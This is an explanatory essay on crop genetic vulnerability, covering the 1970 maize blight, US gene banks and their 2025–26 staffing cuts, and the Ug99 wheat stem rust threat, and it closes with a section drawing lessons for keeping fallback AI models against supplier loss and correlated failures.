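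A stewardship contract is stronger because it makes restraint a condition of buying the seed. The Sm1 agreement places little burden on growers, since the refuge comes ready mixed and leaves only a tenth of their plants unprotected. It would be much harder to persuade growers to accept a contract that barred half of them from growing the best wheat, and much harder to enforce it. Stewardship contracts also require sellers to control the seed supply, since farmers can otherwise save their own seed or buy from a company outside the scheme.

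Licences apply the same principle to breeders. The owner of a patented gene can license it on condition that breeders never release it alone. Ordinary breeders' rights cannot do this, because a competitor who uses the variety as a parent may keep only one of its resistance genes. Genetic engineering partly solves this problem. *Resistance Gene Pyramiding in Wheat (Triticum aestivum L.)* describes stacks of cloned genes inserted at a single place in the wheat genome. Plants normally inherit a stack as one unit, so a breeder who uses it in a cross is unlikely to separate the genes by accident. But the stack cannot protect any gene that another breeder has already released alone.

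## US policy on genetic vulnerability after 1970, and gene banks

Breeders who run out of effective resistance genes have to find new ones, often in old varieties, landraces or wild relatives of the crop, and gene banks store seed of all three. In the United States, a maize epidemic in 1970 drew attention to these collections, although the crop's vulnerability did not come from the resistance genes that breeders were watching.

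### The maize epidemic of 1970

Hybrid maize seed comes from a cross between two inbred parents grown in neighbouring rows. Maize sheds pollen from a tassel at the top of the plant, and seed companies used to pay workers to pull the tassels off the seed-bearing rows so that those plants could not pollinate themselves. In the 1960s the companies replaced most of this work with Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, which stops a plant from producing working pollen. The gene responsible is in the mitochondria, cell structures that maize inherits only from the mother, so all the seed from a sterile mother carried it, whichever father the breeder chose.

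Bauer's *The Corn Blight Problem* estimates that 85–90% of US maize had Texas cytoplasm in 1970. A gene in this cytoplasm made the plants highly susceptible to race T, a new race of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight, until then a minor disease in the United States. Race T produces a toxin that makes mitochondria leak, but only if they contain the protein this gene codes for. Breeders looked for resistance mainly in genes on the chromosomes, where hybrids still differed. According to AgWeb's *When the Corn Died*, the Illinois plant pathologist Art Hooker pointed out in spring 1970 that companies used many inbred lines but nearly all their hybrids had the same cytoplasm.

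There had been earlier warnings. Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, dates the discovery of the new race to 1961, in the Philippines. Researchers in Wisconsin later noticed another disease, yellow leaf blight, on seed-bearing plants with Texas cytoplasm. When they planted pairs of inbreds that differed only in their cytoplasm, only those with the Texas type were susceptible, according to a history from the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2025).

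Race T spread through Florida and other south-eastern states between February and June 1970, and reached Minnesota and Ontario by late August. The usual estimate, that 15% of the crop was lost, comes from comparing the harvest with an earlier forecast of 4.8 billion bushels. The harvest fell about 700 million bushels short, though Bauer notes that drought caused part of the shortfall. *Blight is right* (2012) quotes Darrel Good, a University of Illinois expert on maize yields, who was fairly sure that blight had caused the drop but thought its effect was hard to separate from the weather's.

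The epidemic lasted only one season. Seed companies still had parent lines with normal cytoplasm, so they were able to go back to removing tassels. Much of the 1971 crop was still susceptible, but Bauer credits that year's mild outbreak mainly to a warm, dry spring that allowed early planting and a cool, dry spell in July and August that held back the fungus.

*Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* argues that the industry was unlucky rather than grossly mistaken, since the technology served a useful purpose. Breeders could hardly have foreseen this particular toxin, but they could still have limited how much of the crop carried a single cytoplasm.

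### The study of 1972

The National Academy of Sciences appointed a committee to find out whether other crops were as vulnerable as maize. Its report, the National Research Council's *Genetic Vulnerability of Major Crops* (1972), compared the number of varieties of each crop with the share of land that the leading few covered. The table gives some of its figures for 1969, as reprinted in the National Research Council's *Managing Global Genetic Resources* (1993). The last column gives an upper limit on the effective number of varieties, calculated from those figures as k/S², where k is the number of leading varieties and S is the share of the land they cover together.

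| Crop | Varieties | Leading varieties counted | Their share of the land | Highest possible effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweet potatoes | 48 | 1 | 69% | 2.1 |
| Peas | 50 | 2 | 96% | 2.2 |
| Dry beans | 25 | 2 | 60% | 5.6 |
| Potatoes | 82 | 4 | 72% | 7.7 |
| Cotton | 50 | 3 | 53% | 11 |
| Soybeans | 62 | 6 | 56% | 19 |
| Wheat | 269 | 9 | 50% | 36 |

Hybrids bred from six inbred lines covered 71% of maize land. The committee counted one leading variety for sweet potatoes and nine for wheat, so its percentages are hard to compare between crops without adjusting for the number of varieties counted. The percentages also could not have shown that most maize hybrids shared the same cytoplasm.

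The committee concluded that US crops were genetically vulnerable. According to Duvick's *Genetic Diversity in Major Farm Crops on the Farm and in Reserve*, it advised farmers to grow more varieties of each crop on a large scale, breeders to use more diverse parents and release more diverse varieties, and the government to do more to collect, store and describe the world's disappearing crop diversity.

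### What changed in storage and research

The government already had a plant introduction office, founded in 1898, and a national seed store, opened at Fort Collins, Colorado, in 1958. In the early 1970s the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) and the states began to manage the scattered collections of germplasm (seed or other plant material kept for breeding and research) together as the National Plant Germplasm System.

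The system grew without clear central leadership. The National Research Council's *The U.S. National Plant Germplasm System* (1991) counted more than 380,000 accessions (separately registered samples) and found that the programme's national leader had little authority over budgets or staff at individual sites. Fort Collins was supposed to hold backup copies, but about 60,000 of its 230,000 accessions had no duplicate at another US site. The council recommended making the system an independent agency within USDA's research arm.

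In 1990, Congress passed a law that established the National Genetic Resources Program and specifies that USDA should supply germplasm free of charge, according to slides from USDA's *CGC Chairs Meeting* (2026).

Committees of volunteers from government, universities and companies advise the gene banks on each crop. There were 39 in 1991 and are now 44, according to USDA. They write crop vulnerability statements, which review the threats to a crop and the state of its collection. USDA's *Orientation to Crop Vulnerability Statements* asks the committees to revisit these statements at their regular meetings, usually every year, but the one listed for alfalfa in USDA's *Crop Descriptor Lists, CGC Membership Rosters, Reports, & Vulnerability Statements* dates from 2000. Around 1990 GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that information from the committees was often inadequate, and that USDA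 could not compare crops well enough to set priorities.

The committees can recommend collecting trips and research, but they have no power over what breeders release or farmers sow.

### What changed in farmers' fields

Duvick, who worked for the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred, compared the six leading varieties of each crop in 1970 and about 1980. Their combined share fell from 68% to 38% in cotton and from 56% to 42% in soybeans, but only from 41% to 38% in wheat. In maize, the share of the six leading inbred lines fell from 71% to 43%. Newer varieties had replaced nearly all the leaders of 1970, and Duvick called this turnover "diversity in time".

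Many of the replacements were related to what they replaced. According to the National Research Council's 1993 review, the number of US wheat varieties rose from 263 in 1969 to 429 in 1984, but about 400 winter wheats traced back to 74 ancestors. A comparison of proteins in maize hybrids sold in 1981 and 1986 found no change in diversity. It is also unclear how much of the improvement the 1972 study caused. Duvick expected farmers to have more varieties to choose from because a law protecting breeders' rights had attracted more private companies. The law would probably have attracted them even without the epidemic.

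J. Artie Browning, who had proposed the zones for oat resistance genes, was less satisfied. He argued to tree breeders in 1974 that getting rid of Texas cytoplasm had cured a symptom and left maize too uniform (Browning 1974, *Diversity*). He suggested returning to the diversity of about 1960, when farmers grew hybrids bred from four inbred parents. These hybrids vary more from plant to plant than hybrids bred from two.

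Most breeders did not consider genetic vulnerability a serious problem in their crop. Of the 101 heads of breeding programmes who answered Duvick's survey in 1981, 10% called it serious, 44% had some concern and 46% had none. Wheat breeders, who had repeatedly seen rust overcome their varieties, were the most worried.

Pinto beans are the clearest case of a warning that proved right. Adams, a contributor to the report, ranked the bean-growing states by risk, based on how alike bean varieties were on 36 traits and how much area each variety covered. Colorado and Wyoming ranked highest in 1977. Most growers there kept planting the same susceptible varieties, and in 1981 and 1982 a rust epidemic reduced the region's pinto yield by 25–50%.

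USDA researchers then tested 1,118 bean samples from the gene bank for rust resistance, and breeders released two pinto lines that resisted 33 races of the fungus. But susceptible varieties still covered 40% of the pinto land in Colorado and neighbouring parts of Nebraska and Kansas in the late 1980s. By 1993 USDA had stopped surveying which varieties farmers planted, so nobody could update the 1972 table.

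### How a gene bank works

Collectors gather seed from farms and wild places and record where each sample came from. Breeders also donate varieties and unfinished breeding lines. At Fort Collins, staff label each sample, check the species and test whether the seed is alive. They dry it at 5 °C and 24% relative humidity, seal it in foil packets or tubes, and store it at −18 °C or in the far colder vapour above liquid nitrogen.

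By a common rule of thumb, a seed's storage life doubles with every one-point drop in its moisture percentage and every 5 °C drop in temperature. Drying wheat from 12% moisture to 7% and cooling it from 25 °C to 5 °C would make it last about 500 times as long (2⁵ × 2⁴). The rule becomes unreliable for very dry or frozen seed, so staff at Fort Collins take out a few seeds every 10 to 20 years and see how many germinate.

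When too few seeds germinate, or the packet is running low, gene bank staff have to sow some and harvest fresh seed. This is slow and can change the sample. If one plant in 20 of a wheat landrace carries a useful resistance gene, and staff regrow the landrace from 50 plants, the chance that none of them has the gene is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. With only 20 plants, it is 36%. Staff also have to grow samples of cross-pollinating crops apart from each other to keep out stray pollen.

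Gene banks cannot rely on dried seed for some crops. Apples and potatoes do not breed true from seed, so gene banks maintain them as living plants and freeze buds or shoot tips in liquid nitrogen as a backup. Cocoa and mango seeds die if they dry out.

A breeder who wants seed from a gene bank searches a database and orders a small packet. The US system sends out about 200,000 samples a year from 22 sites. Its collection exceeds 600,000 accessions of more than 200 crops, according to an opinion article in Agri-Pulse, a farm policy news service. CGIAR, a network of international agricultural research centres, has 11 gene banks with over 700,000 accessions between them.

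### Backup copies and the Syrian collection

A fire, a war or a failed freezer can destroy a collection, so gene banks keep copies elsewhere. In February 2026 the gene bank at Fort Collins held about 431,000 seed accessions from the US system. It also stored 282,000 in "black box" deposits, which it keeps for other institutions without opening or distributing them.

The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, cut into a mountain on a Norwegian Arctic island, has held black box deposits from around the world since 2008. Norway owns the building, but depositors still own their seed and pay nothing to store it. The vault has room for 4.5 million samples and contains more than 1.3 million. The United States has sent 156,950 samples, equal to about a quarter of its whole collection. As of March 2026, it had made no deposit since September 2023.

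When the Syrian civil war began, ICARDA, the CGIAR centre for dry regions, kept about 150,000 accessions near Aleppo, including many landraces and wild relatives of wheat and barley. It had sent copies of about 116,000 to the Svalbard vault by the time the fighting cut it off from its gene bank. In 2015 it became the first institution to withdraw seed from the vault, starting with about 38,000 samples. Staff regrew them in Lebanon and Morocco, made further withdrawals in 2017 and 2019, and sent fresh copies back to Svalbard.

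The backup worked, but restoring the collection took years of fieldwork, because a packet in Svalbard holds only a few hundred seeds, which must be multiplied before they can supply breeders. ICARDA also had experienced staff who could move to other countries, and several years to ship copies before it lost access. A gene bank that burned down overnight would lose everything it had not already copied.

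### Money and staff in 2025 and 2026

USDA's gene banks were behind on regrowing their seed before the recent staff cuts. A 2023 strategic plan warned that the delays were increasing the risk of seed dying in storage. The Agri-Pulse article puts the system's annual budget at $38 million. In 1988, USDA's main research agency spent $13.8 million on the principal sites, or about $37 million in 2025 prices. If the two figures cover similar work, funding has barely kept up with inflation while the number of accessions has grown by more than half.

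In February 2025 the Trump administration fired many recently hired federal employees, including gene bank staff. One was Neha Kothari, appointed four months earlier to improve the system's management. Science's *U.S. gene banks, key to new crops, hobbled by Trump job cuts* (2025) reported that USDA was reinstating Kothari but had given no sign of reinstating the others. Most of the agency's research scientists later got their jobs back, a union official told Agri-Pulse, but many technicians and support staff did not. According to *Ohio Crops at Risk as Federal Cuts Disrupt Seed Preservation*, many scientists whom a court had reinstated still had not returned, which put that year's regrowing at risk.

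Losing technicians matters because accessions must be regrown continuously. If each of 600,000 accessions needs regrowing every 40 years, a gene bank system must regrow 15,000 a year. Losing a fifth of that capacity would add 3,000 accessions to the backlog each year, and nobody would notice until seeds started to fail germination tests. Gustin and Aldhous (2026) calculated in *Under Trump, the Department of Agriculture Has Ditched Conservation and Climate Efforts* that USDA as a whole lost 21% of its workforce in 2025. The share lost at the gene banks may have been different.

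In a 2026 reorganisation, USDA is closing its research centre at Beltsville, Maryland. Byars (2026), in *This USDA lab has studied threats to food and farms for decades*, reports that scientists there were still looking for new jobs or preparing to move in September. Beltsville's staff help acquire samples, keep records for the whole system and send seed abroad, though the centre has no large seed collection. In 2025 about 14,000 samples passed through its inspection station on their way to 45 countries. Guarino (2026), in *The NPGS after Beltsville*, worries that splitting this team between sites would scatter its expertise, and notes that USDA has not clearly explained what will happen to the team.

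USDA plans to move some collections and to use some of the money once meant for Beltsville to design a central seed distribution centre in Ames, Iowa. In July, several scientific societies asked Congress to hold hearings before USDA relocates the national soybean collection and a large collection of maize genetic stocks (Martin, 2026, *Congress Urged to Review USDA Collection Relocation*).

Research on crop DNA has fared better. *USDA bolsters crop sequencing research with $180m initiative* (Daily, 2026) reports that USDA announced $180 million for crop genomics in October, despite a tighter budget for 2027. Sequencing does not keep seed alive, though it can help breeders choose which samples to order.

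### From a stored seed to a new variety

When a new strain of stripe rust overcame the wheat resistance gene Yr15 in 2025, British researchers returned to a collection of landraces that A. E. Watkins, a Cambridge botanist, had gathered from some 30 countries in the 1920s and 1930s. Of these landraces, 827 survive. In *Watkins landraces contain novel sources of Puccinia striiformis f. sp. tritici*, Lewis et al. (2026) exposed two groups of them to a sample of the new strain: 33 already known to resist the Warrior races of stripe rust, from which the new strain had evolved, and 11 known to be susceptible to Warrior. Of the 33, 32 were resistant to the new strain.

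The researchers had picked landraces with a good record, so the result does not show that 97% of old wheats resist the new strain. The new strain differs from its Warrior ancestors mainly in its ability to overcome Yr15, so resistance from other genes should usually still work. The test used only one sample of the rust. The 32 landraces may also carry the same few resistance genes, which would give breeders fewer than 32 new options.

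Farmers cannot simply sow the landraces, which tend to be tall, fall over when fertilised and yield far less than modern wheat. A breeder has to move the resistance into a modern variety, and most of the work comes before the first field trial. These are rough times for winter wheat in Britain:

| Step | Years |
|---|---|
| Locate the resistance gene and develop a DNA test for it | 1–3 |
| Backcross to a modern wheat three or four times | 2–4 |
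| Cross with the best current lines and breed until the offspring are uniform | 2–5 |
| Compare the new lines in the breeder's own trials | 2–3 |
| Complete official tests and recommended-list trials | 3 |

The steps take 10 to 18 years in total, although breeders can save time by overlapping some of them. The first two are called pre-breeding because they produce parents for breeders rather than varieties for farmers.

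As with multilines, the unwanted genes closest to the resistance gene are the hardest to remove by backcrossing. If a gene for weak straw separates from the resistance gene in only 5% of offspring, the two will still be together after four backcrosses 81% of the time (0.95⁴). A DNA test for both genes makes removal much faster, because among 60 seedlings that inherit the resistance, there is a 95% chance that at least one has lost the gene for weak straw.

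Companies have little incentive to pay for work that takes so long and that competitors can use as soon as a variety reaches the market. Duvick complained that US universities, which had done much of this work, were turning to breeding finished varieties in the hope of royalties. John Innes Centre's *Heritage wheat protecting future harvests* describes a government-funded project that covers the early steps for the Watkins landraces, moving the resistance into modern wheat. The project has links to CIMMYT, the CGIAR centre for wheat and maize, so that breeders abroad can use the resistance too.

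Breeders facing a new disease therefore start with material that is closer to release. In 1980 US wheat programmes had 4,061 lines in advanced yield trials, any of which could have reached farmers within a few years. Duvick's survey found that breeders of all five crops often got the pest resistance they needed from such lines. Some of that resistance came originally from landraces. When a new virus disease struck maize in the southern Corn Belt, breeders found resistance in a modern inbred line that had inherited it from a Cuban maize, through a cross made years before anyone needed the gene.

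### Whether stored diversity goes out of date

Critics of gene banks object that frozen seed stops evolving while pathogens keep changing. A landrace in a farmer's field is exposed to new pathogen races every year, and plants that resist them leave more seed. Browning saw the benefits of this evolution in Israel, where wild oats grow alongside crown rust and the shrub on which it reproduces. In one small valley, 30% of the oat plants collected had a crown rust resistance gene. He called for "gene parks" for all major crops, where plants and their diseases could keep evolving together.

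The Watkins result suggests that stored genes can nonetheless stay useful for a long time. Those landraces spent decades in storage and still resist a rust strain first seen in 2025. Disuse may even have helped, because a fungus gains no advantage from overcoming a resistance gene that is absent from farmers' crops. But a landrace cannot acquire new resistance or adapt to a hotter climate while it is in storage.

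Poor records are a more immediate problem for breeders. The 1993 review reports that their most frequent complaint was a lack of reliable information about what each sample was and how it performed, which forced them to screen large numbers almost blindly. A big collection may also be less varied than its size suggests, since it partly reflects where collectors went. A sample's origin can reveal little about its resistance to disease. In Duvick's example, when sorghum downy mildew appeared in Texas maize, several ordinary Corn Belt lines were resistant, but a set of lines from Mexican, Central American and Caribbean maize had no resistance. The Watkins wheats are unusually well documented, because researchers have sequenced the DNA of all 827.

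Conserving crops on farms can keep them evolving. Rice growers on the Yuanyang terraces, for example, swap landraces and change seed because of disease. Researchers can also keep crops evolving deliberately. Since 1984, a French programme has grown copies of the same mixed wheat populations at sites around the country without choosing which plants to keep. Within about ten years, the northern populations were flowering later than the southern ones.

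But a population that adapts to one place can lose genes that would be useful elsewhere, which gene banks are meant to prevent. Growers may also replace a landrace with a variety that sells better, as many in Yuanyang did, and the landrace is then lost unless someone has stored its seed.

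## The Ug99 stem rust threat and the international watch for wheat rust

In the 1998–99 season, researchers found a new race of stem rust, known as Ug99, in Uganda. It could overcome Sr31, a resistance gene in wheat varieties around the world, and many scientists feared a global epidemic. Wheat breeders then made one of their largest searches through gene banks.

### Why the failure of Sr31 caused alarm

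Sr31 came to wheat on a piece of rye chromosome. Breeders began using it in modern varieties in 1960, according to *Association mapping of resistance to emerging stem rust pathogen races*. It spread widely, partly because the same piece carried resistance to other diseases and often raised yields. Sr31 still controlled stem rust almost four decades later, so it seemed to meet Johnson's definition of durable resistance.

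Ug99 could also overcome many other resistance genes in widely grown wheats, which is why *Emergence and spread of new races of wheat stem rust fungus* (Singh, Hodson and colleagues, 2015) calls it a serious threat to food security. It could attack more than 80% of the wheat lines developed by CIMMYT, the wheat and maize centre in Mexico, according to *Long‐term surveillance reveals hybridization by nuclear reassortment and intercontinental spread* (Hovmøller, Thach and colleagues, 2026). *Stem rust resistance in North American spring wheat to Ug99* (Gill, Conley and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 85–90% of the North American varieties and breeding lines in earlier tests were susceptible to Ug99 and other East African races. These percentages don't measure crop losses, which also depend on the weather and on when the spores arrive.

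Norman Borlaug helped publicise the danger in 2005. The programme that became the Borlaug Global Rust Initiative (BGRI) then began to coordinate research on the disease. The Gates Foundation gave Cornell University $26.8 million for this work in 2008, and the foundation and the British government added $40 million in 2011.

### Spread and new variants

Researchers found Ug99 in Kenya in 2001, Ethiopia in 2003, Sudan and Yemen in 2006, and Iran in 2007, according to CIMMYT's *Status Summary* (2021). By 2021 they had identified 15 variants in 14 countries, as far south as South Africa.

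A race's name sums up how it fares on 20 standard test wheats. Each letter gives the result for four of them, and T means that all four became diseased. The table shows how the group overcame further important genes:

| Race | First sample | Important genes overcome | Countries by 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTKSK (the original Ug99) | 1998–99 | Sr31 | 10 |
| TTKST | 2006 | Sr31, Sr24 | 6 |
| TTTSK | 2007 | Sr31, Sr36 | 5 |
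| TTKTK | 2014 | Sr31, SrTmp | 5 |
| TTKTT | 2014 | Sr31, Sr24, SrTmp | 2 |

TTKST caused epidemics in Kenya in 2007, a year after it was discovered there. TTKTT was found in Iraq in 2019 and then in Nepal, where two samples from November 2023 were the first evidence of Ug99 in South Asia. TTKTT infected 18 of the 20 test wheats.

### From a diseased leaf to a warning

The Nepal samples show how long it can take to identify and report a new race. Nepali researchers collected the leaves in early November from wheat grown for fodder in a mountain district, and the Global Rust Reference Center in Denmark had them by 25 November. Its staff identified the Ug99 group from DNA in the dried leaves, but to name the race they also had to revive the fungus, multiply it on living plants, infect the test wheats and wait 16 days. They published their findings on 28 March 2024 in Patpour, Justesen and Hovmøller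 (2024), *First report of Ug99 Wheat Stem Rust (Puccinia graminis f. sp. tritici)*.

That was 124 days after the samples arrived, long enough for eight or nine generations of rust in a growing crop if each takes two weeks. The Iraqi result took longer. Researchers collected 27 samples in 2019, but only seven were still alive when a laboratory in Turkey tested them. Nazari, Al-Maaroof and colleagues published the result in October 2021, in *First Report of Ug99 Race TTKTT of Wheat Stem Rust*.

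A portable DNA test called MARPLE can identify a strain within 48 hours of sampling. Researchers first used it on stem rust in South Asia in July 2024, according to John Innes Centre's *MARPLE diagnostics*, and their result matched the Danish laboratory's. The test cannot fully replace greenhouse work, because a strain can gain new virulence while its DNA markers stay the same. *Wheat Stem Rust Back in Europe* (Patpour, Hovmøller and colleagues, 2022) gives the 15 races of the Ug99 group as the clearest example of this in stem rust.

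Farmers can get warnings before anyone has identified the rust race. Ethiopia's early warning system combines field reports of rust with weather forecasts to estimate where the wind will carry spores and whether they can infect the wheat there. It issues a seven-day forecast daily. Rust then takes about two weeks to develop on the crop, so farmers can have up to three weeks' notice, according to *Pathways to wheat self-sufficiency in Africa*.

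Warnings are of little use without fungicide, so the Ethiopian government also set up reserve stocks, and the national bank opened a desk for fungicide imports. The warning system has reached hundreds of thousands of smallholders, and a study based on household surveys and interviews found that it benefited them. A related advisory project, which also sends rust alerts, has reached 373,606 farmers through 6,566 local advisers, according to *Enhancing Climate Resilience through Tailored Agro-Climate Advisory Services in Ethiopia*.

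The results of surveys and race tests go into shared databases and online maps, so breeders in countries that Ug99 has not reached can see which of their resistance genes it overcomes elsewhere.

### Testing the world's wheat in Kenya and Ethiopia

To avoid bringing Ug99 into their own countries, breeders outside Africa sent seed to Njoro in Kenya and Debre Zeit in Ethiopia for field tests. Byrne and Cisar report in *The Global Effort to Identify Resistance to Stem Rust Race Group Ug99* that nearly 600,000 wheat samples from dozens of countries were tested at Njoro between 2005 and 2018, or about 43,000 a year.

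In the nurseries Gill and colleagues describe, staff sow each test wheat in metre-long rows near rows of highly susceptible wheat. At Njoro, they inject the susceptible plants with about a millilitre of water containing spores of several Ug99 races. Spores from these plants then infect the test rows, and researchers record the type of rust pustule and how much of each plant is diseased. Some of the susceptible plants at Njoro carry the gene Sr24, but races that can overcome it still infect them. At Debre Zeit, staff also use races from outside the Ug99 group.

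Gill and colleagues tested 383 spring wheats from a Minnesota breeding programme. As seedlings, 82% resisted TKTTF, a stem rust race unrelated to Ug99, but very few resisted the other three races in the study. Several lines still resisted stem rust well as adult plants in African field trials. Seedling tests alone would have missed this resistance. Some of it was traced to one region of a wheat chromosome.

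Gene banks also supplied resistant material. In Kenya, researchers tested 2,500 samples from the US collection. A landrace gathered in Bosnia and Herzegovina in 1971 was moderately resistant over eight seasons, and they traced its resistance to what appeared to be a new major gene.

### Several major genes or several partial ones

Breeders could combine major genes in a pyramid or combine several genes for partial resistance. Variants of Ug99 had overcome Sr24, Sr36 and SrTmp within about 15 years of its discovery, which left fewer major genes for a pyramid.

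CIMMYT put much of its effort into partial resistance, starting with Sr2, the old gene from emmer wheat. According to slides published by Farm Foundation, a US agricultural policy organisation, Sr2 alone cuts the severity of stem rust by only about 30%. If four genes each had that effect independently, severity would fall to 0.7⁴, or 24%, of its level on a susceptible plant. Real combinations may not follow this calculation, but CIMMYT breeders have found that four or five genes for partial resistance can bring a plant close to immunity.

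In March 2009, Almeida reported for the news site SciDev.Net that researchers had developed about 60 such wheats by repeatedly exchanging breeding material between Mexico and Njoro. The researchers accepted somewhat weaker protection in the hope that it would last longer. The main drawback is that breeders must grow the plants to adulthood amid heavy disease to see which are best.

Kingbird, one of the successful wheats, combines Sr2 with other partial genes. Geleta, Badebo and colleagues (2025), in *Proceedings of Adaptation, Demonstration and Piloting of Irrigated Wheat Project*, found that it was still the dominant variety in three irrigated districts of Ethiopia in 2024, although farmers had begun moving to newer ones. Robin, a Kenyan variety released for its resistance to Ug99, relied on the major gene SrTmp, which new Ug99 races overcame by 2014. Robin now serves as one of the highly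 susceptible wheats at Njoro.

By 2018, countries had released more than 100 varieties with at least moderate resistance, based partly on results from the Njoro tests. Some breeders have also returned to major genes with better tools. Researchers cloned Sr62 from a wild grass collected in Israel and inserted it into a susceptible wheat, which then resisted every known strain of stem rust. They recommend using the gene only when it is stacked with other resistance genes.

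### Epidemics from other races

Ethiopia's worst recent stem rust epidemic came from TKTTF, a race outside the Ug99 group. Many Ethiopian farmers had switched to the wheat variety Digalu after a stripe rust epidemic in 2010. Digalu resisted both stripe rust and Ug99, but its stem rust resistance depended on the gene SrTmp, which TKTTF can overcome.

In 2013–14 the new race struck an estimated 20,000–40,000 hectares, probably sown with Digalu, according to *Evaluation and identification of stem rust resistance genes*. Yields fell by about half on average, and some fields lost their whole crop. *Wheat rust epidemics damage Ethiopian wheat production* reports that households have responded to repeated rust outbreaks by growing more varieties and planting more land with resistant ones.

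Stem rust also returned to Europe, where it had caused little trouble for more than 60 years. It appeared in several places in Germany in 2013 and damaged thousands of hectares of wheat in Sicily in 2016. An epidemic in western Siberia in 2015 affected more than a million hectares and cut yields by up to 20–30%.

Patpour and colleagues examined 459 samples of the stem rust fungus from Europe and Siberia, mostly from 2016 to 2021. They found no Ug99, but they did find unrelated races that could overcome Sr31. In areas of Spain where barberry grows, 22 of 28 races could do so, as could one race from Siberia. The fungus reproduces sexually on barberry, which helps explain why these Spanish areas had so many races. Keeping Ug99 in Africa would therefore not have been enough to protect Sr31.

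### Why the feared epidemic has not come

Resistant varieties probably helped most in East Africa, where Ug99 was already widespread. *Allelic variation of Avr genes in highly virulent strains explains severe wheat stem rust epidemics* reports that the original race caused major epidemics there in the 2000s, but other races caused the more recent ones. This would be expected if the new varieties stopped Ug99, though fungicides and competition between races may also have contributed.

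Europe and North America have avoided Ug99 mainly because it has not arrived or established itself there, rather than because their wheat is resistant. Distance, wind and luck may be part of the reason. Patpour and colleagues tested 54 European wheats as seedlings and found 46 susceptible to the original Ug99 and 48 to TTKTT. Most of the North American wheats in earlier tests were also susceptible. In 2025, European researchers were still warning that widely grown varieties had little resistance to stem rust (Patpour 2025, *Wheat rust network meeting in Europe*).

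The risk in South Asia is harder to judge. Surveys from 2016 to 2022 found very little stem rust in India, which researchers put down to unfavourable weather and resistant varieties. But almost seven million hectares in central and southern India are highly prone to the disease, according to *Virulence and genetic analysis of Puccinia graminis tritici in the Indian sub-continent*. One expert consulted for a 2026 economic study was confident that stem rust posed no major threat to the region in the foreseeable future, while another pointed to modelling in which spores could blow in from Yemen.

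CIMMYT says early detection was a main factor in preventing stem rust in Nepal from spreading, but chance seems to have mattered more. Farmers had removed the infected fodder wheat by December 2023, months before the laboratory report, and then planted crops such as potatoes, which stem rust cannot infect. Further surveys prompted by the discovery found no stem rust in Nepal during the main wheat season, or in Pakistan, Bangladesh or Bhutan. The discovery also gave breeders a reason to test South Asian varieties against TTKTT, since some that resist the original Ug99 may not resist this newer race.

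The monitoring network has also been useful for tracking stripe rust. Hovmøller and colleagues used samples from 41 countries to identify ten cases in which stripe rust had spread between continents, seven of which had a major effect on epidemics. They could compare the samples because laboratories had agreed on common methods after the alarm over Ug99.

### Funding and the outlook in 2026

The Gates Foundation and the British government fund the current early warning project, Wheat DEWAS, which brings together 23 organisations. USAID, the US government's aid agency, helped adapt the portable DNA test for stem rust, but the United States closed the agency in 2025. Britain is also cutting its aid budget. It is unclear how much rust monitoring these cuts have ended or will end.

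*A crop disease without borders*, a 2026 CIAT policy brief by CGIAR researchers, calls for countries to share the cost of monitoring and breeding. It says that CGIAR has 27 active breeding programmes working on stem rust resistance for 35 countries, covering about a third of the world's wheat area, and that these programmes depend on continued donor support.

The brief's estimates come from Schiek, Petsakos and colleagues (2026), in *The potential impact of wheat stem rust on global agricultural supply, demand*. They asked 11 experts in 2021 how often stem rust would strike each region and how much yield it would destroy. The answers ranged from losses of 10–20% every year in East Africa to 0–5% once a decade in South Asia. The researchers then put these losses into a model of world food markets for 2026–2050 and compared the results with a future in which stem rust stays at its level before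 Ug99:

| Effect | Average year | Years with outbreaks in many regions |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in wheat production (million tonnes) | 2.3–6.1 | 6.6–19.8 |
| Fall as a share of world production | 0.25–0.65% | 0.7–2.1% |
| Additional people at risk of hunger (millions) | 1.0–2.6 | 3.2–10.1 |

South Asia had the largest increase in the number of people at risk of hunger, even though the experts expected little disease there. In the model, losses elsewhere raised wheat prices and led the region to export more grain, leaving less for its own consumers. The brief's main argument for shared funding is therefore that a country can benefit from rust control abroad even if its own wheat is safe.

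The figures for the worst years depend heavily on timing. Schiek and colleagues chose one of many possible schedules, in which outbreaks coincide in 2030 and every five years after that. They also assumed that farmers and traders respond immediately and that trade flows freely, though governments might restrict exports during a real shortage. They estimated the cost of stem rust returning, but not the benefit of any particular budget for controlling it.

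## What crop diversity programmes suggest for keeping fallback AI models

Many organisations now rely on the same few AI models, much as wheat growers rely on the same few resistance genes. If a model has a flaw, is attacked or is withdrawn by its maker, or if the maker faces a legal order, all the model's users can be affected at once. Crop programmes suggest four ways to limit the damage. An organisation can use several models side by side, a government can assign different models to different agencies, a public body can store spare models in working order, and users can share reports of failures. All four depend on having another model that does not share the problem.

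### The order against Anthropic in 2026

According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, was the first frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) that the US government approved for classified networks. Anthropic's July 2025 contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon later asked Anthropic to waive these limits, and the company refused. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told all federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months, and the defence secretary announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk.

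Outside the Pentagon, the Treasury, the State Department and the health department all confirmed that they were complying with the order, according to Goodwin (2026), another law firm. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that a judge struck down the wider ban in August but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

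Claude had not malfunctioned, so an agency could have switched to a capable model from any other company, even one that made the same mistakes. The defence company Lockheed Martin told Fortune (2026) that it expected little disruption because no part of its work depended on a single supplier of language models. A shared flaw is harder to guard against, because models from different companies often get the same questions wrong.

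### Programs and models that fail together

Software engineers met this problem decades ago in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program separately and the computer takes the majority answer. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides whether radar echoes come from a threat, then ran each version on a million test cases. Six versions never failed, but two or more of the others failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent.

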